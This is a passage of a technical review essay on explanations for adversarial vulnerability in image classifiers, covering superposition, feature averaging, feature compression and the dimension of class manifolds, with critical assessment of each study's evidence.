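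Ordinary images cause little interference because most features are absent from any one image. Five unrelated features at strength 0.5 would typically shift the reading by 0.11. A ReLU with a bias of −0.3 would usually remove that error, but it would hardly reduce a shift of 1.6. Gorton and Lewis argue that networks learn negative biases like this, which remove interference until an attacker coordinates it. They also argue that the attacker can exploit the overlaps again at every layer.

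However, the example gives the attacker a lot of freedom. In an image network, the attacker controls only the pixels, and the earlier layers limit which combinations of features a small perturbation can produce.

### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a toy model that Elhage and colleagues designed in 2022. The network compresses 100 features linearly into 20 values, then tries to reconstruct all 100 with a ReLU layer. If most features are absent from most inputs, they seldom interfere with one another, and the network learns to store more of them.

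Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks and varied the share of features present in an input from 100% down to 10%. They then attacked each network with one gradient step, a tenth as long as an average input, to worsen the reconstruction. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network stores features in pairs that point in opposite directions. The dip may occur because raising one feature of a pair pushes the reading of the other below zero, and the ReLU then removes it.

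This test changes the inputs as well as the storage. Gorton and Lewis argue that the input change should, if anything, hide the effect, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs for an attack to pass through. They also tested whether making networks robust changes how they store features, by training new networks on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than normally trained ones. In one pair they compared in detail, the average interference in the normally trained network was about twice that in the robust one. Many of the robust networks were harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too.

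Real image networks are harder to study because nobody has a full list of their features, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's values by adding up a few directions from a large learned set. They tested versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with adversarial perturbations of different sizes. When limited to 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time, the autoencoders reconstructed the layer values of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign that those networks have less superposition, and they could think of no other explanation.

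One alternative explanation is that robust networks use fewer features at a time. An autoencoder limited to eight directions can reconstruct a layer with eight active features better than one with sixteen, even if all sixteen directions are perpendicular. The data explanation also predicts fewer features, because adversarial training discourages networks from using non-robust ones.

Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoders' directions than clean images did, 1.1 times as many after the first layer and two to four times as many after the third block. This is consistent with attacks exploiting interference from layer to layer, but a perturbation that grew for other reasons could also activate extra directions.

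A decisive experiment would reduce superposition in a real network, leave everything else unchanged and measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to do this, so they can't tell how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition. They still consider it a possible primary cause.

### Linear networks with and without overlap

Stevinson and colleagues gained more control by studying only the overlap between classes. In their synthetic task, each input contains evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A purely linear network compresses the input into $m$ values and computes $k$ logits from them. The correct class is known for every possible input, so they could exclude perturbations that change which class is correct.

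When the network had as many dimensions as classes ($m = k$), it gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Networks with fewer dimensions than classes were vulnerable. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, so the number of classes per dimension mattered more than the total number of classes.

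All of these networks are exactly linear, which is further evidence that linearity alone does not cause adversarial examples. In the crowded networks, evidence for unrelated classes affects the comparison between two classes, and a linear network adds up those effects. Stevinson and colleagues argue that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive. They therefore describe their account as a refinement of the linear explanation.

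They also derived the best perturbation of a given 2-norm for moving an input from class $j$ to class $c$. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ is the direction from which the network reads class $j$, then

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_c-w_j).$$

The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction given by this formula. The match is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits. On a linear network, PGD should follow that gradient whether or not the classes overlap.

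The results on transfer are more informative. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights to store seven classes in two dimensions. When the evidence for different classes was independent, the networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When neighbouring classes in a ring tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to similar weights, while Ilyas and colleagues had attributed it to shared features of the data. The two explanations are compatible, because correlations in the data led to similar weights in this experiment.

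To study photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the logits of several image classifiers. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions helped predict how an attack would affect the eight classes that were neither its source nor its target. The correlation was 0.80 when the narrow layer had two values and 0.33 when it had ten. They found a similar pattern in vision transformers without a narrow layer, where strong weight decay had reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used.

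However, the overlaps could predict an attack's side effects without making the attack possible. In vision transformers, widening the narrow layer from two values to ten reduced the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, almost as low as for ten evenly spread directions (0.11). Accuracy under attacks of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, although clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't simply a lack of capacity. The figures also suggest that overlap between classes in the last layer causes little of the vulnerability, since removing most of that overlap hardly improved accuracy under attack. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

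### Feature averaging

Networks can be vulnerable even when they have plenty of room for every feature. Suppose images come in ten perpendicular patterns, five for each of two classes, and each image contains one pattern at strength 1. A network could give every pattern its own unit with a threshold of 0.5, so that faint traces of the other patterns would have no effect. Or it could use two units, one that adds up the five patterns of the first class and one that adds up those of the second.

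Both networks classify clean images correctly, but the second is easier to fool. An attacker can lower each pattern of the correct class by 0.1 and raise each pattern of the other class by 0.1. The correct class's sum falls from 1 to 0.5 and the other rises from 0 to 0.5, so the two classes tie. These ten changes are perpendicular, so their combined length is 0.32, about a third of the length of a single pattern. With 100 patterns, changes of 0.01 would be enough, and their combined length would be 0.1. With $k$ patterns, the attack needs a change only $1/\sqrt k$ as long as a single pattern.

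Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that gradient descent finds the second kind of solution in a model of this type. The weights of every unit for a class end up pointing along the average of that class's patterns. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had conjectured this result for a similar model and shown that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version solves the problem.

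The proof fills a gap in the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues knew that a network with hidden layers could represent a robust function, which left open why training doesn't find one. In Li and colleagues' model, a robust ReLU network exists, but gradient descent finds one that responds almost linearly to the attack. The theorem requires that

- the patterns are exactly perpendicular and equally long, each image is one pattern plus Gaussian noise, and the two classes have similar numbers of patterns;
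- the network has two layers, training changes only the first, and the number of units is proportional to the number of patterns;
- the initial weights and the learning rate are very small;
- the number of input dimensions is at least proportional to $k^{10}$.

For ten patterns, $k^{10}$ is ten billion, about three million times the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Li and colleagues say that these conditions may be stricter than necessary, and they observed the same averaging when they simulated ten patterns in 3,072 dimensions.

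In the model, more detailed labels make the network more robust. If the network learns to identify individual patterns, gradient descent gives each pattern its own units. Li and colleagues proved that adding up the pattern probabilities for each class then produces a classifier that withstands perturbations up to a fixed fraction of a pattern's length. They also tested this on photographs by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A ResNet18 trained on the ten original labels was more robust at telling the groups apart than one trained on the two group labels. Still, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already learn from ten labels and can have a robust accuracy of 0%. They might still average the different patterns within each class, but this experiment didn't test that.

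### Deciding on too few features

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are fragile because they base their decisions on only a small part of the available evidence. In one example, an image with $d$ values is the sum of $d$ random patterns, each added or subtracted, and the sign of the last pattern determines the class. A linear network that gives every image a score of exactly 1 or −1 has to ignore the other patterns, so it can use only the part of the last pattern that is perpendicular to all of them.

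In 100 dimensions, the whole pattern has a length of about 10, but the perpendicular part has an average length of only about 0.8. A perturbation slightly longer than the perpendicular part changes the answer. That part stays about the same size as the number of dimensions grows, whereas a classifier that picks the nearest of all $2^d$ possible images tolerates a perturbation that grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

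Gao and colleagues present this as an alternative to the linear explanation. They point out that almost every classifier, including the best possible one, withstands far more random noise than worst-case noise, so this gap can't explain why networks are so fragile. They are right about the gap, but linearity does cause the fragility in their example. A linear classifier has to discard most of the useful pattern to cancel the others, while the nearest-image classifier, which isn't linear, can use all of it.

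Their main proofs cover networks that are exactly linear, with random Gaussian patterns and prescribed scores. A theorem for non-linear networks assumes that the tangent approximates the network accurately near the image. They tested image classifiers on only five MNIST digits and four ImageNet photographs of spaniels. For each spaniel, they found the closest photograph of an Afghan hound and compared the difference between the two pictures with the network's gradient. The difference and the gradient were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities mostly below 0.01.

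Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses only a small part of what separates the breeds. But two photographs of dogs also differ in pose, lighting and background, differences a good classifier should ignore. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that the network relies on too few features.

### How large is the set of images in a class?

If a network's decision depends on only a few directions, an image can move far in all the others without changing class, so the set of images the network assigns to that class extends in almost every direction. Salvatore and colleagues measured this using a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, which they define as all the inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To collect samples, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability exceeds 0.9.

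Their main measure of the samples' dimension is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples' positions along them are uncorrelated, the ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. A second measure uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours and gives only a lower limit when the dimension is high.

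The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a normally trained CNN on CIFAR-10, and about 10 for real photographs of one class, which Salvatore and colleagues use to represent the human concept. The nearest-neighbour measure gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 for a ResNet-50 and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch "exponential misalignment" because volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension. Most of the sampled images look like noise to a person.

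The size of these sets doesn't seem to depend on the concept. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, had a participation ratio above 135,000 both for photographs of rooms and for a string of meaningless letters.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that such large sets cause adversarial examples, because a set that extends through nearly all of image space comes close to every image. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks tended to have lower participation ratios, and their sets lay farther from random starting points. Even the most robust had ratios of about 250. Samples looked like the right object only in the most robust networks, and only for a few classes with low ratios, such as a deer class with a ratio of 80.

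### A mechanism or a description?

The evidence that dimension causes vulnerability is weaker than the correlation suggests, partly because of the sampling method. Each search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident enough. If a tiny change is enough, the samples remain almost identical to the starting noise, which varies equally in every direction. A very fragile network will therefore almost automatically have a participation ratio close to the maximum. High dimension may bring a class closer to every image, but with this method, short distances also produce a high measured dimension.

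Strictly speaking, the sets have the same dimension for every network, robust or not. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if it is more than 90% confident about one image, it is also more than 90% confident about all images close enough to it. The set therefore extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions. Networks differ in how evenly the samples spread across those directions.

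Salvatore and colleagues also offer a mechanism in a toy model, where the set is an ellipsoid placed at random in image space. As its dimension rises from very low to 3,072, its root-mean-square distance from a random image falls from about 22 to about 7. A perturbation of length 7 is still four times the longest that the usual CIFAR-10 bound allows, and more than sixty times the median distance to an error in Paiton and colleagues' normally trained ResNet-50. The model therefore explains why a larger dimension brings the set closer, but not why real errors are so near.

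Linearity could easily produce sets this large. In a linear classifier with two classes, a flat boundary separates the classes. Restricting evenly spread samples to one side of it reduces their variation in only one direction, so their participation ratio would be about 3,071 or slightly more. In a linear network with ten classes, at most nine directions affect the answer, so the ratio would be at least about 3,063. This is almost the same as the figure measured for the normally trained CNN, although the sampling method differs.

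But a robust linear classifier, such as the one for Nakkiran's black and white images, also has sets this large, because each of its classes fills about half of image space. One of the robust CNNs that Salvatore and colleagues tested is a less extreme example. Its robust accuracy is 43.21%, yet the participation ratio for its frog class is 3,016, hardly lower than in the network with a robust accuracy of 0%.

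The dimension of these sets is therefore, for now, better evidence of how a network's classes fill image space than of why they fill it that way. Nobody trained any of the 18 networks specifically to lower the dimension. Training a network directly for lower dimension, without using adversarial examples or flattening its slopes, would test whether dimension has an effect of its own.
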